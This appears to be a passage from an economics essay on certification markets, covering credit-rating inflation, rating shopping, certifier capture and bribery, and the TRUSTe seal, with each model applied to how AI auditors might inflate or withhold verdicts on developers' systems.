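In the paper's main example, a firm that believes its product is good with probability θ can sell it for θ² once buyers share that belief. The certifier offers the same empty certificate at every price from 0 to 1. A firm that believes the probability is 0.8 pays 0.64 for its certificate. Buyers see that price, infer the firm's belief and pay 0.64 for the product. Every firm breaks even whichever price it picks, so none has a reason to misrepresent itself. The certifier earns 1/3 on average. It offers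 no tests, although tests that revealed true quality would raise the total value to 1/2.

A certifier holds back information because an informative test most attracts strong firms, which expect to pass. If it sold such a test cheaply to weak firms, strong firms would choose that contract too, unless the certifier discounted theirs. When information is valuable enough, the certifier fully tests the strongest firms and limits what it learns about weaker ones. This works only if customers can see which contract a firm bought. If an AI developer's contract with its auditor is private, customers can't learn from the price.

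A certifier can also gain from random error. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) models a market in which firms know their quality but buyers see a score that includes noise. Buyers can't tell a weak firm with a lucky score from a strong one with an unlucky score, so firms that barely qualify sell for more than they are worth, which makes them willing to pay for a certificate. Once the standard deviation of the noise exceeds about 37 per cent of that of quality, the certifier's profit rises with the noise. The profit levels off at about 1.6 standard deviations of quality, so this certifier, unlike Lizzeri's, can't take everything. Because the model treats the noise as given, it explains why a certifier might neglect to improve a poor test but is weaker evidence that a certifier would spoil a good one.

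| Model | Aim of whoever designs the certificate | What the firm knows at first | What buyers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizzeri | Profit from a flat fee | Its exact quality | Whether quality exceeds a minimum |
| Harbaugh and Rasmusen | Accurate public estimates | Its exact quality | A pass, sometimes with exact grades at the top |
| Asseyer and Weksler, certifier | Profit | Only the average | Exact scores, from firms that took the test and did well |
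| Asseyer and Weksler, regulator | Accurate public information | Only the average | Exact scores above a cutoff and one grade below it |
| Ali and colleagues | Guaranteed profit | Only the average | A noisy score, if the firm pays to disclose it |
| Celik and Strausz | Profit from a menu of contracts | Part of the truth | All that the firm knows, but limited test results |
| Bertomeu and colleagues | Profit, with noise given | Its exact quality | A score with random error |

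Lizzeri's model and Harbaugh and Rasmusen's use nearly the same arithmetic. If quality is evenly distributed, a pass raises an adviser's price by 1/2 wherever the pass mark lies. Lizzeri's certifier takes that gain as its fee and sets the mark at the bottom to attract as many customers as possible. Harbaugh and Rasmusen's certifier uses the gain to persuade firms to go to the trouble of applying, and sets the mark in the middle, where the result is most informative to buyers. The public may therefore see the same word, "approved", from a certifier that is exploiting firms and from one that is trying to inform buyers.

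### Approved, graded or unpublished

Approval is binary partly because a measurement either matches a reference value or doesn't. But a certifier could publish a score alongside each approved fingerprint. If an auditor scored one pipeline 51 and another 95 but published only "approved" for both, the pipelines' attestations would look equally good to a customer. Either Lizzeri's account or Harbaugh and Rasmusen's could explain why the auditor withheld the scores.

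Retesting a sample of approved pipelines would help show whether Lizzeri's account or Harbaugh and Rasmusen's fits better. Lizzeri's would fit better if the approved pipelines ranged from barely useful to excellent and the auditor had rejected only harmful ones. Harbaugh and Rasmusen's would fit better if the pass mark were demanding and many usable pipelines fell below it. Another test would be to make applying cheaper, for instance by subsidising the staff time that developers spend on an audit. A certifier that wanted to inform the public could then publish finer grades without losing applicants, while Lizzeri's monopolist would keep the crude verdict and raise its fee.

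Neither account fits a chip vendor's short scale of status labels very well. Machines don't apply for a grade, so the vendor doesn't need to persuade anyone to take part, and it earns its money from selling chips. It may use only a few grades because customers' software can act on them more easily, or because it wants to group its weaker products with its stronger ones. Convenience is the more likely reason if the vendor publishes the details beside the label, while self-interest is more likely if it withholds them from customers who ask or moves the boundary between grades whenever many of its own machines would drop below it.

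A test report may go unpublished for several reasons. The product-safety certifier Underwriters Laboratories typically keeps exact results confidential, which fits Harbaugh and Rasmusen's view that firms are more willing to be tested if nobody will learn that they barely passed. Security may be another reason, as it is for redactions. Or the developer may have seen a bad result and hidden it, as in the models of Asseyer and Weksler and of Ali and colleagues. Rating agencies have long given issuers preliminary ratings, and in 2009 the US Securities and Exchange Commission noted that investors don't know when an issuer has sought one.

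To tell these motives apart, outsiders need to know which tests took place. If developers had to register each test before it began, customers could count the missing reports and draw their own conclusions. Security concerns can explain why a developer removes the description of a flaw, but not why it withholds the overall score. A separate charge for the right to publish would suggest the pricing that Ali and colleagues describe.

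Making AI developers publish their audits without also requiring the audits could backfire. Ali and colleagues cite a 1985 result by Matthews and Postlewaite about sellers who don't yet know their quality. These sellers take a test and publish the result if disclosure is voluntary, but don't take the test if they must disclose any result they obtain. The Illinois law does require audits for frontier developers.

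## When does a certifier inflate its verdicts, and does competition stop it?

A certifier inflates its verdicts when it gives favourable ones more often than its own findings justify. The certifiers in the previous models might reveal little, but they kept to the rule they announced. Credit rating agencies don't bind themselves in this way, so an agency that privately considers a bond risky can still call it safe. The fear of losing future business may be the only thing that stops it. Many economists began studying rating inflation after 2007, when large numbers of mortgage securities with the top rating, AAA, collapsed.

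### When a lie pays

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, derive a simple condition for inflation. An issuer wants to sell an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability *p*. A single agency assesses the investment correctly with probability *e*, then proposes a rating that the issuer can buy and publish or turn down. A fraction *a* of investors are naive. They take a published rating at face value and think no worse of an investment without one. The other investors understand everybody's incentives. Every investor will buy one unit of an unrated investment, but will buy a second only if confident that it is good.

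No issuer pays to publish a bad rating, so the agency earns this fee only by saying "good". Suppose it says "good" when its analysis points to "bad". Investors catch the lie if the investment really is bad (probability *e*) and then defaults (probability *p*). From then on they ignore the agency, which loses future profits worth *r*. A lie therefore costs the agency *e* × *p* × *r* on average, and it lies whenever its fee is higher than that.

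The fee depends on what an inflated rating is worth to the issuer. If the agency calls everything good, sophisticated investors learn nothing from the rating and won't pay the price of a good investment. Naive investors still buy two units each at *V*(G), the value of an investment that has earned its good rating, so the issuer takes in 2*aV*(G). Without a rating, it could have sold one unit to everybody at *V*(0), the value of an unrated investment. It will pay up to the difference, and the agency calls everything good if

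2*aV*(G) − *V*(0) > *epr*.

Suppose each unit pays 1, or nothing if it defaults, with *e* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.5. An honest good rating leaves a 5 per cent chance of default, so *V*(G) is 0.95. An unrated investment defaults a quarter of the time, so *V*(0) is 0.75. If 60 per cent of investors are naive, an inflated rating brings the issuer 1.14 instead of 0.75, a gain of 0.39. A lie has a 45 per cent chance of exposure, so the agency inflates if its future business is worth less than 0.39/0.45, or about 0.87. If half of investors are naive, the gain is 0.20 and the threshold is 0.44. If fewer than about 39 per cent are naive, the issuer does better without an inflated rating, so the agency gains nothing by lying, even if it doesn't care about its reputation.

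In this example, an agency stays honest only if its future business is worth more than about 2.2 times (1/0.45) what it could charge for one inflated rating. An honest agency must also charge no more than *epr* for a good rating, because at a higher fee sophisticated investors would know that it had a reason to lie.

More accurate analysis doesn't necessarily make the agency more honest. With 60 per cent of investors naive, raising accuracy from 0.7 to 0.9 lifts the critical value of *r* from 0.77 to 0.87, because a good rating from a more accurate agency sells for more, and this outweighs the greater risk of exposure. The model also assumes that when an investment defaults, investors can tell whether the agency lied. If they could tell only half the time, the agency's future business would have to be worth twice as much to keep it honest, which is a larger effect than that of accuracy.

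Bolton and colleagues expect more inflation in booms, when investors check less carefully and fewer defaults expose a lie. In the example, rarer defaults are not enough by themselves to increase inflation, because they also raise the price of unrated investments, which makes a rating less valuable. Lowering *p* from 0.5 to 0.3 leaves the critical value at 0.44 when half of investors are naive, but raises it from 0.87 to 1.16 when 60 per cent are.

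The thresholds also depend on the version of the model. In the 2009 draft, the agency can charge one fee before its analysis and another for publication. In a revised draft, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) kept the inflation condition but used a single fee and reduced each value by the return investors demand. If investors demand 0.45 for the first unit and 0.76 for the second, *V*(G) falls to 0.19 and *V*(0) to 0.30, and the agency inflates only if more than 79 per cent of investors are naive. The condition is therefore more useful for showing what encourages inflation than for predicting how much will occur.

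Naive readers are also less of a danger when a rater can commit to its policy in advance. Boleslavsky and Shadmehr study an analyst who can do so and who faces a penalty for exaggerating. Under some conditions, the analyst's ratings become more informative as the share of naive investors grows.

### Honest raters and hidden ratings

Published ratings can be too high even if no agency lies, because issuers choose which ratings to publish. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp (2009) model agencies that report their findings truthfully but make random errors. An issuer collects several ratings and shows investors only the best one, a practice called shopping. Each rating is right on average, but if the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best of two ratings is on average about 0.56 standard deviations too high, and the best of three about 0.85.

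Suppose a firm's AI adviser deserves a score of 70, the pass mark is 75, and auditors' honest scores vary around the deserved score with a standard deviation of 5. A single auditor would pass the adviser about 16 per cent of the time. If the firm hires two auditors and publishes the better score, the chance of a pass rises to 29 per cent, and with three it rises to 40 per cent. A customer who knew that the firm had hired three auditors could subtract about four points from the published score to correct for this, but one who assumes there was only one audit will take the score as it stands.

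An issuer benefits from shopping for ratings only when certifiers disagree. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that ratings of simple assets are too similar to make shopping worthwhile, while complex assets leave more room for error. In their model, more competition makes the upward bias in ratings worse, because each new agency gives the issuer another chance to get a high rating by luck.

Bond issuers could shop for ratings. Bolton and colleagues quote a finding by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that an agency typically got paid only if the issuer used its rating. They also quote Brian Clarkson, then president of the rating agency Moody's, who acknowledged that there was a lot of shopping and that the market didn't know which agencies had seen a deal without being hired to rate it. After 2005, a growing share of subprime mortgage deals carried two ratings instead of three. That pattern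 fits shopping but doesn't prove it, since issuers might also have skipped the third rating to save a fee.

An issuer can also adjust the product until it passes. Bolton and colleagues describe an issuer who responds to a bad rating by dividing the investment into slices and making the senior slice just safe enough for a good rating. In their example, all investors are naive and buy more of the slice than its risk justifies. The 2010 draft lists this among three distortions, but the abstract of the published article, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), mentions only the effects of competition, booms and trusting investors. An AI developer could similarly retrain a system until it barely passed an auditor's test. Retraining might improve the system, but a customer who assumed it was as safe as the average passing system would overestimate its safety.

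### Privileges attached to the label

A certifier can even sell inflated verdicts to people who know they are inflated. Bank regulators have let banks hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so a bank may want a bond with a high rating even if it doubts that the bond is safe. Opp, Opp and Harris (2010) show in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* that if the regulatory advantage is large enough, the agency stops gathering information and sells inflated ratings. The investors in their model have rational expectations, so they don't take the ratings at face value.

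The earlier 100 AI pipelines, of which 30 are sound, illustrate the effect. Suppose an approval that customers trust is worth 20 to the owner of a sound pipeline. A new rule then gives the owner of any approved pipeline a benefit worth 10, perhaps reduced legal liability. A certifier that approves only the sound pipelines can charge their owners 30 each and collect 900. If it approves everything, customers stop trusting it, but each of the 100 owners will still pay 10 for the benefit. The certifier collects 1,000 and doesn't have to inspect anything. In this example, it earns more by approving everything whenever the benefit is worth more than about 8.6.

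Opp, Opp and Harris (2013) find that a smaller privilege always increases the number of high ratings but can make ratings either more or less informative. So a rise in approvals after a government begins to reward them would not by itself show that certifiers had become less careful.

Some evidence suggests that a rating's official status matters separately from its content. In 2003 the SEC recognised a Canadian agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service, for regulatory purposes. According to Bolton and colleagues, Kisgen and Strahan found that the recognition changed the effect of Dominion's ratings on bond yields only where regulations made the status important.

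A model by Efing compares bank capital rules that depend on ratings with rules that ignore them. If ratings are honest, a regulator can use them to restrain risky banks without cutting investment across the board. If the agency and the bank collude, ignoring the ratings is better than using them without disciplining the agency, but welfare is highest when the regulator keeps using them and does discipline it.

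### Reputations built and spent

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) study a rating agency that earns its reputation through its record. In Bolton and colleagues' summary, the agency may rate accurately until investors trust it, then use that trust to collect fees for inflated ratings. The temptation is greater when complex products bring in more of its income. A long record of accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about the next verdict than it seems, particularly if that verdict is unusually valuable to the client.

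Bolton and colleagues show a related effect with two periods. In the second period, the agency has no future business to protect, so it inflates its ratings. In the first, it protects its reputation only to exploit it later. It rates honestly in the first period if the second period's business is more than 1/(*ep*) times as valuable as the first's, or about 2.2 times in the earlier example. An agency can expect that much growth at the start of a boom but not near the end.

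A certifier's reputation can make it less accurate even when it gets nothing extra for a favourable verdict. *Two-sided reputation in certification markets* (Bouvard and Levy, 2013) models a certifier that charges every applicant the same fee in advance. Sellers with good products want an accurate certifier, while sellers with bad ones want a certifier that buyers trust but that sometimes makes mistakes. A certifier known to be very accurate loses the bad sellers' business, so it may put less effort into finding flaws to win them back. A certifier known to be careless has the opposite incentive and becomes more accurate.

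Cole and Cooley (2014), in *Rating Agencies*, are more optimistic. They dispute the common view that ratings lost their value once issuers began to pay for them, and argue that in equilibrium an agency's concern for its reputation ensures sound ratings. How well reputation restrains an agency depends largely on how severely the market punishes failure. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, but Bolton and colleagues note that nothing similar happened to the rating agencies after the financial crisis. American courts had usually protected them from lawsuits by treating ratings as free speech. Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, argues that the US reforms of 2010 failed too. Reputation does little to restrain an agency if investors have to keep using it after it misled them.

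### Does a second certifier help?

In Lizzeri's model, a monopolist sells a certificate that carries almost no information, but competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything. Suppose one certifier sells the same "approved" label to every AI adviser, and a rival publishes exact scores for a lower fee. Owners of the best advisers switch to the rival, because exact scores are worth more to them than a label they share with mediocre products. The average quality behind the label then falls, which gives owners of the next-best advisers a reason to leave, and so on until hardly anyone wants the label.

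Bolton and colleagues find that a second agency can make matters worse, even if both are honest. Two independent agencies, each with an accuracy of 0.9, disagree 18 per cent of the time. The issuer then publishes the good rating and hides the bad one. The two ratings cancel out, so each unit is worth 0.75, but naive investors pay 0.95. The figures below use their 2009 model with 60 per cent of investors naive, and give the average loss across all investors.

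| Agencies' behaviour | Loss with one agency | Loss with two agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest, or the only agency honest | 0 | 0.04 |
| Every investment called good | 0.24 | 0.29 |

Naive investors bear all of these losses. Two inflating agencies do more harm than one because two good ratings look more convincing and support a higher price. But two honest agencies are far better for investors than one that inflates, so competition could still be worthwhile if it made agencies honest.

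Competition has two opposing effects on honesty. When an issuer can already get one good rating, a second adds little, so the most an agency can charge for an inflated rating falls from 0.39 to about 0.05. Each agency then has less to gain from lying, but also less future profit to lose. In the 2010 draft's two-period version, these effects cancel exactly, so an agency in a market of two inflates under the same condition as a monopolist. The second agency only lets issuers shop for ratings.

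A second honest agency causes harm in Bolton and colleagues' model because naive investors see one good rating and don't ask whether the issuer hid another. Lizzeri's buyers, by contrast, treat a missing certificate as bad news. The two models also differ on whether certifiers can commit to a disclosure rule, but that can't explain the harm. If all of Bolton and colleagues' investors were sophisticated, issuers would gain nothing from shopping for ratings. Hiding results also matters, as the 2010 draft finds that requiring issuers to buy ratings from both agencies would be more efficient than letting them choose.

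Competition between certifiers can hurt even buyers who understand everything if sellers hold several certificates. In Bouvard and Levy's model, if a seller can hold only one certificate, good sellers go to the more accurate certifier and bad sellers have to follow them, so competition rewards accuracy. If sellers can cheaply hold two, they apply to both certifiers. Two careful inspections would deter bad sellers, so each certifier can attract more business by being less accurate, especially if the other is strict.

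### Evidence from bonds

Outsiders rarely see what a rating agency privately concluded, so it is hard to distinguish inflation from an honest mistake. Griffin and Tang came unusually close to seeing it by comparing actual ratings with the results of an agency's own credit model. They studied collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool loans or bonds and divide the income into slices. The AAA slice is paid first. Bolton and colleagues report the results from a 2009 draft of the study, which covered deals from 1997 to 2007.

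The agencies almost always adjusted the model's results upwards. The adjustment to the size of the AAA slice grew from 6 per cent in 2003 to 18.2 per cent in 2007, and larger adjustments tended to precede more downgrades. Factors that might have justified the adjustments, such as a manager's earlier deals or extra protection for investors, did not explain them well. The adjustments increased a CDO's value by $12.58 million on average. Of the AAA slices, 98.6 per cent failed to meet the agencies' own reported standard for AAA.

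Benmelech and Dlugosz point to a cause that requires no dishonesty. CDOs were so similar that any error in a rating model affected many of them. This helps explain why so many failed together, but not why the agencies kept adjusting their models' results in the issuers' favour. Those adjustments are the best evidence of inflation, though they don't show whether the analysts knew the adjustments were unjustified.

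Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery studied securities backed by subprime mortgages and by Alt-A mortgages, a category between subprime and prime. They measured how much of each deal would absorb losses before the AAA slice did, adjusting for the deal's overall risk. This protection shrank as the market boomed between 2005 and mid-2007, and deals from those years later suffered much larger downgrades than earlier ones. Deals with poorly documented loans did especially badly, which fits the idea that complex or opaque products encourage ratings inflation and ratings shopping. But Bolton and colleagues' 2009 draft cited an earlier version of the study as finding no overall systematic decline in standards. The evidence of a decline therefore depends partly on how one adjusts for risk.

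Rating agencies seem to have treated large and repeat customers better. He, Qian and Strahan found that mortgage securities issued during the boom years of 2004 to 2006 lost more of their value if they came from larger issuers. Faltin-Traeger found that an agency that had rated a deal more favourably was more likely to win the issuer's next one. An agency that rated more of an issuer's deals was also less likely to be the first to downgrade that issuer's securities. Twelve firms arranged 80 per cent of the subprime mortgage deals in an SEC sample, so losing one as a customer could be expensive.

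Some investors appear to have taken top ratings at face value. Adelino found that the initial yields on lower-rated slices of mortgage securities predicted later defaults and downgrades, which suggests that their buyers had information beyond the rating. The initial yields on AAA slices predicted neither, as one would expect if their buyers relied on the rating alone, though this doesn't show what share of all investors were naive.

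The best-known evidence on competition concerns corporate bonds. Becker and Milbourn studied the growth of Fitch as a third large agency in a market dominated by Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), comparing industries and years in which Fitch's market share differed. Where Fitch's share grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became less closely related to bond yields and worse at predicting default. Shopping is an unlikely explanation because, as Bolton and colleagues note, Moody's and S&P rated virtually every corporate bond issue that had a rating. If Fitch's growth did cause the change, the older agencies more likely became more lenient to protect their business.

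Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the Fitch evidence and attributed the pattern to differences between industries rather than to competition. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012) found that when S&P began to rate insurers, a market that A.M. Best had dominated, it required higher quality than A.M. Best did for an equivalent rating. Insurers that were better than others with the same A.M. Best rating tended to seek a second rating from S&P. Competition apparently helped those firms stand out, much as one would expect from Lizzeri's model.

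Researchers also disagree about whether several ratings protect investors. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that deals with only one rating were downgraded more often and more sharply, and so did Ashcraft and colleagues, though such deals made up only about 1 per cent of the latter's sample. Griffin and Tang found no sign that CDOs with several ratings defaulted less.

### The TRUSTe seal

A badge that might appear beside an AI adviser's answer is more like a web seal than a bond rating. TRUSTe sold seals to websites that met its privacy requirements. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Benjamin Edelman compared certified sites with other popular sites, using data from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as spam and unwanted software. About 5.4 per cent of the TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the others.

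This doesn't prove that TRUSTe misreported its findings. SiteAdvisor tested for problems that TRUSTe's privacy rules may not have covered, so a site could follow its privacy policy and still send spam. Untrustworthy sites also had more reason to buy a seal, since well-known companies could attract visitors without one. A seal with easy requirements would therefore attract the sites that visitors most needed to avoid. Edelman found no such pattern for a competing seal from the Better Business Bureau, which was stricter and less common. Visitors who treated the two seals as equivalent would have trusted TRUSTe's too much.

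In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused TRUSTe of deceiving the public. TRUSTe had said it rechecked certified sites every year, but according to the FTC it had skipped the check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to settle for $200,000. The seal looked the same whether or not a site had been rechecked, so visitors could not see when it had last passed. Attestation would not have solved this problem, because a matching fingerprint doesn't show when an auditor last checked the site.

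### The conditions in AI auditing

AI auditing has several conditions that encourage inflated verdicts. Developers normally pay their auditors, and there are so few leading developers that each is an important client. There is no agreed standard, so auditors can reach different verdicts in good faith, and a developer can gain by shopping around for a favourable one. Since the White House accord doesn't require publication, the developer could announce that verdict and not mention the others. It is not known whether any developer has done this.

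An inflated verdict on an AI system is probably harder to catch than an inflated bond rating. A default is public and has a date, but a customer whose AI adviser favours expensive funds may notice only that her savings have grown slowly, or notice nothing. If the chance of exposure were 5 per cent instead of 45, an auditor's future business would have to be worth 20 times the extra fee for an inflated verdict, instead of 2.2 times, to keep the auditor honest. A dangerous cyberattack would attract far more attention, but investigators might still be unable to tell whether the auditor had lied or missed the flaw.

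Outsiders can't easily tell how much an auditor gains from a favourable verdict. A fee that doesn't depend on the verdict removes the direct motive in the inflation condition, although the auditor may still hope for another contract. The share of naive readers is also unknown and surely varies. A bank buying an AI system can employ people to read the whole audit report, but a brokerage's retail customer may see only a badge.

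Market growth probably encourages auditors to be honest for now, because new laws are likely to bring them more work and make a good reputation worth protecting. A clean record from these years would therefore be weak evidence of how auditors will behave once growth slows. Developers can also hold several certificates at once, which makes certifiers less accurate in Bouvard and Levy's model. But the certifiers in that model all examine the same quality, while OpenAI's four embedded assessors study different questions and so compete less directly.

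Governments could add to the pressure by rewarding favourable verdicts. The Illinois audit requirement creates demand for auditors but does not reward a pass. Private buyers can create that reward without a law. If a company's purchasing department rejects every supplier without a certificate but never reads the report behind it, suppliers will pay for the certificate even if it contains no information.

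## When can a certifier be bought or pressed into a false verdict?

Suppose an auditor finds that an AI adviser is worthless, and the firm that built it offers the auditor money to certify that it is good. Customers can't see the offer and will learn how good the adviser is only after using it. Economists call this kind of hidden deal capture, a term that also covers pressuring a certifier into a verdict it knows is false. If customers who discover the lie never trust the auditor again, the auditor will refuse the bribe only if its future business is worth more than the bribe.

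In *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, Strausz (2004) describes some real cases. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's false accounts and allegedly received other lucrative work in return. A German laboratory carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE (mad cow disease), mainly to cut its costs, and the government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle. Strausz notes that documented cases are rare, so certifiers usually seem to resist capture.

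### The bribe and the business at stake

In *Informational opacity and honest certification*, Pollrich and Wagner (2013) work out how much future business a certifier needs to stay honest. In each period, a new firm chooses how much effort *e*, between 0 and 1, to put into a product. The product turns out good with probability *e* and is otherwise worthless. Buyers pay 1 for a product they know to be good and nothing for one without a certificate. A single certifier tests products at no cost, reveals exactly which are good, and charges a flat fee *f*.

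Suppose effort *e* costs a firm *e*²/2. Only a firm with a good product pays the certificate fee *f*, so a firm expects to earn *e* × (1 − *f*) before the cost of its effort. Its best choice is *e* = 1 − *f*, so the certifier earns *f* × (1 − *f*) per period on average. The certifier maximizes this by charging 1/2, which leads firms to choose an effort of 1/2 and gives the certifier an average profit of 1/4 per period.

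A firm with a bad product would earn nothing honestly but could sell the product for 1 with a false certificate, so it will pay a bribe of almost 1. Buyers discover the lie when they use the product, and the certifier loses all its later profits. The discount factor *d* is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. The certifier stays honest if

(1/4) × *d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 1, which means *d* ≥ 0.8.

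Pollrich and Wagner's general condition for refusing the bribe is that the discount factor *d* must be at least *v*/(*v* + profit), where *v* is the value of a good product. Here that is 1/1.25, or 0.8 again, which corresponds to an interest rate of 25 per cent per period. If a period is a year, a certifier whose owners want a 15 per cent return will refuse the bribe. But if it also has a one in five chance each year of going out of business for unrelated reasons, its discount factor falls to about 0.70 and it will accept.

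Hidden payments are awkward to make, so a bribe may be worth less to the certifier than it costs the firm. If only half the value reaches the certifier, the discount factor required to keep it honest falls from 0.8 to 0.67. The US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 tried to block one route for hidden payments by separating auditing from consulting. Strausz warns that this could backfire, because an auditor that earns less from its clients has less to lose by being caught.

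### Why a vague certificate is harder to sell

Pollrich and Wagner's main result is that a less patient certifier can stay honest by publishing less precise verdicts. Suppose the certifier introduces two grades. It gives the top grade to two-thirds of good products, chosen at random, and the lower grade to all other products. Of 60 products, 30 are good, and 20 of those get the top grade. The other 40 include 10 good ones, so a product with the lower grade sells for 1/4. The certifier charges 1/4, and every firm pays.

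Firms still choose an effort of 1/2, and the certifier still earns 1/4 per period, but bribery is less profitable. A firm with a bad product would have paid the fee of 1/4 anyway, so a bribe of 1 brings the certifier only 3/4 more than honest grading would, which is also the difference in price between the two grades. The certifier now stays honest if its discount factor *d* is at least 0.75. If *d* is between 0.75 and 0.8, it can stay honest only if its grades are vague.

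The random grading creates a second temptation, because a firm with a good product would pay extra to be sure of the top grade. Buyers wouldn't notice this bribe, since the product is good. This temptation is the smaller one in this example, as a discount factor of 0.67 is enough for the certifier to resist it, but it can become the main one when effort has a different cost. The certifier then has to give good products the top grade more often, which gives firms more reason to make them, so buyers' suspicion of the certifier can raise quality.

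A simple pass can have the same protective effect. In another of Pollrich and Wagner's examples, a product is worth 0, 1/2 or 1, and the two higher values are equally likely. If the certifier publishes only that a product is worth more than zero, a certified product sells for 3/4, so no firm will pay a bribe of 1. The required discount factor falls from about 0.88 to 0.84. Pollrich and Wagner report 0.84 and 0.80, which imply a higher profit than their assumptions produce, but the pass lowers the factor by about the same amount either way.

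An AI auditor might therefore publish only "approved" to protect itself from bribery, as well as for commercial and informational reasons. Lizzeri's certificate is the extreme case. Nearly every firm can buy it, so nobody needs to bribe the certifier, but it also gives firms no reason to improve their products. The published version of Pollrich and Wagner's work, *Imprecise information disclosure and truthful certification* (2016), warns that regulators who intervene against imprecise verdicts could cause the market to fail, especially where certifiers earn little from a good reputation.

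### Higher fees and fewer certifiers

Strausz studies a certifier that reports quality exactly when quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. As in the earlier calculation for exact grades, only firms with quality above 2*p* pay a fee of *p*, and uncertified products sell for *p*, their average quality. If inspection costs nothing, the ordinary monopoly fee is 1/4. An uncertified firm will pay a bribe of up to 1 − *p* for a certificate of perfect quality, so the certifier stays honest if

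(1 − 2*p*) × *p* × *d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 1 − *p*.

At the monopoly fee, this requires a discount factor of about 0.857. If the fee rises to 0.293, the requirement falls to 0.854. A certifier with a discount factor between these figures can be honest only by charging more than the profit-maximising fee. A slightly higher fee barely reduces its profit, because profit is flat around its peak. However, the higher fee leads some firms of middling quality to sell without a certificate, which raises the price of uncertified products and makes a false certificate worth less.

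The effect is tiny in this example. Charging too little is much more dangerous, because a fee of 0.1 would raise the requirement to 0.918. A customer who learned that an auditor had charged an unusually low fee would have reason to wonder how much business the auditor was protecting.

Strausz also concludes that honest certification tends towards a single certifier. If two certifiers split the market equally, each has only half the future profit to lose, but a firm will pay either of them the same bribe it would pay a sole certifier. With a discount factor of 0.95, a sole certifier can be honest at a fee as low as 0.056, while two must each charge at least 0.122. With a discount factor of 0.9, a sole certifier must charge at least 0.131, and no fee would keep two honest. Certifiers competing on price therefore undercut each other down to the lowest fee at which a sole certifier can be honest,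 and only one can survive at that fee.

The same reasoning explains why firms hire outside certifiers. Suppose ten firms take turns to sell one product each. A firm that vouches for its own product has to wait ten periods to benefit from a good reputation, so it needs a discount factor of at least 0.96 to stay honest. A certifier that serves all ten needs only 0.854, because it earns the benefits of honesty from every firm but can sell only one false verdict before buyers catch it.

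Strausz notes that buyers don't need to see the fee when there is only one certifier. When certifiers compete, buyers need to see the fees so that they can refuse to trust a certifier that charges too little, but a customer of an AI service rarely knows what the audit cost. Strausz's argument also assumes that buyers will abandon a certifier caught lying, which is hard when they have little choice, as with the rating agencies after the financial crisis.

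### Pressure from important clients

A client that wants a false verdict can threaten to leave instead of offering a bribe. Suppose the client supplies a share *s* of the certifier's future profits. If the certifier refuses, it loses that share. If it gives in, it keeps the client but has a probability *x* of being exposed and losing all its future profits. It therefore gives in whenever *s* is greater than *x*.

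A certifier with 20 equal clients risks losing 5 per cent of its business by refusing one of them. If exposure would cost it all its business, a 10 per cent chance of exposure is enough to keep it honest. A certifier with four equal clients risks losing 25 per cent by refusing one, so a 10 per cent chance is too low. Patience doesn't help, because the discount factor affects both losses equally. More profitable clients don't help either if each client's share of the business stays the same. If exposure would cost the certifier only half its business, the chance of exposure needed to keep it honest doubles.

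A client that controls access can be worth more to an evaluator than the fees it pays. Suppose an evaluator gets 10 per cent of its income from an AI developer's fees, and another 20 per cent from donors who give because it can examine that developer's unreleased models. If the developer withdrew access, the evaluator could lose 30 per cent of its income. The evaluator can be aware of this risk even if the developer never mentions it.

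Credit rating agencies appear to favour issuers that give them more business. Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured debt ratings*, studied 672 deals backed by mortgages and other loans, most of them European. They measured how much business each issuer gave each of the three main agencies, and allowed for differences between issuers and for the risk of each deal. When an issuer gave an agency one standard deviation more business, the agency's ratings implied a lower yield premium, by 41 per cent of the average premium. The difference was larger for complex deals and during the boom of 2004 to 2006.

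An issuer may also send more work to an agency because the agency is already lenient, so this correlation doesn't show that dependence came first. Either way, the agency gains from being lenient. Frenkel (2015), in *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation*, argues that in markets with few issuers, agencies try to build a reputation for credibility among investors and a private one for leniency among issuers. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found that agencies were slower to downgrade companies whose borrowing costs would rise as a result, particularly when those companies were among the agencies' most profitable clients.

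Auditors of company accounts have sometimes been stricter with the clients they depend on most. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) examined 499 local offices of the five largest US accounting firms. The largest client of each firm supplied under 0.2 per cent of its business, measured by clients' sales, but an average client supplied about 8 per cent of its local office's. Any leniency caused by dependence should therefore have appeared in how offices treated their biggest clients. Among 2,439 companies in possible financial trouble, auditors were more likely to issue a warning about a company's survival if it was a large client of their office.

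Reynolds and Francis attribute this to lawsuits and damage to reputation, which are both worse when the client is large. They calculated that investors suing over a 10 per cent fall in General Motors' value could claim more than any of the five firms earned worldwide in a year. Rating agencies had usually escaped liability in court. The study used accounts from 1996, before the Enron scandal, and Francis held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the five firms. It still shows that a certifier that depends on a client need not be lenient if the penalty for a mistake grows with the client's size. Australia's auditing standard was more cautious, suggesting that no client should supply more than about 15 per cent of an office's fees.

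Pressure can sway a certifier without a bribe, as a Brazilian mining disaster shows. In January 2019 a dam holding mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho and killed 272 people. The German inspection company TÜV SÜD had certified the dam as stable four months earlier. According to the BBC's *Brazil dam*, emails show that the company's staff knew their analyses did not meet the official safety level. Investigators say the staff got round this by attaching conditions to the certificate that were unlikely to be met at a mine, such as having no explosions nearby.

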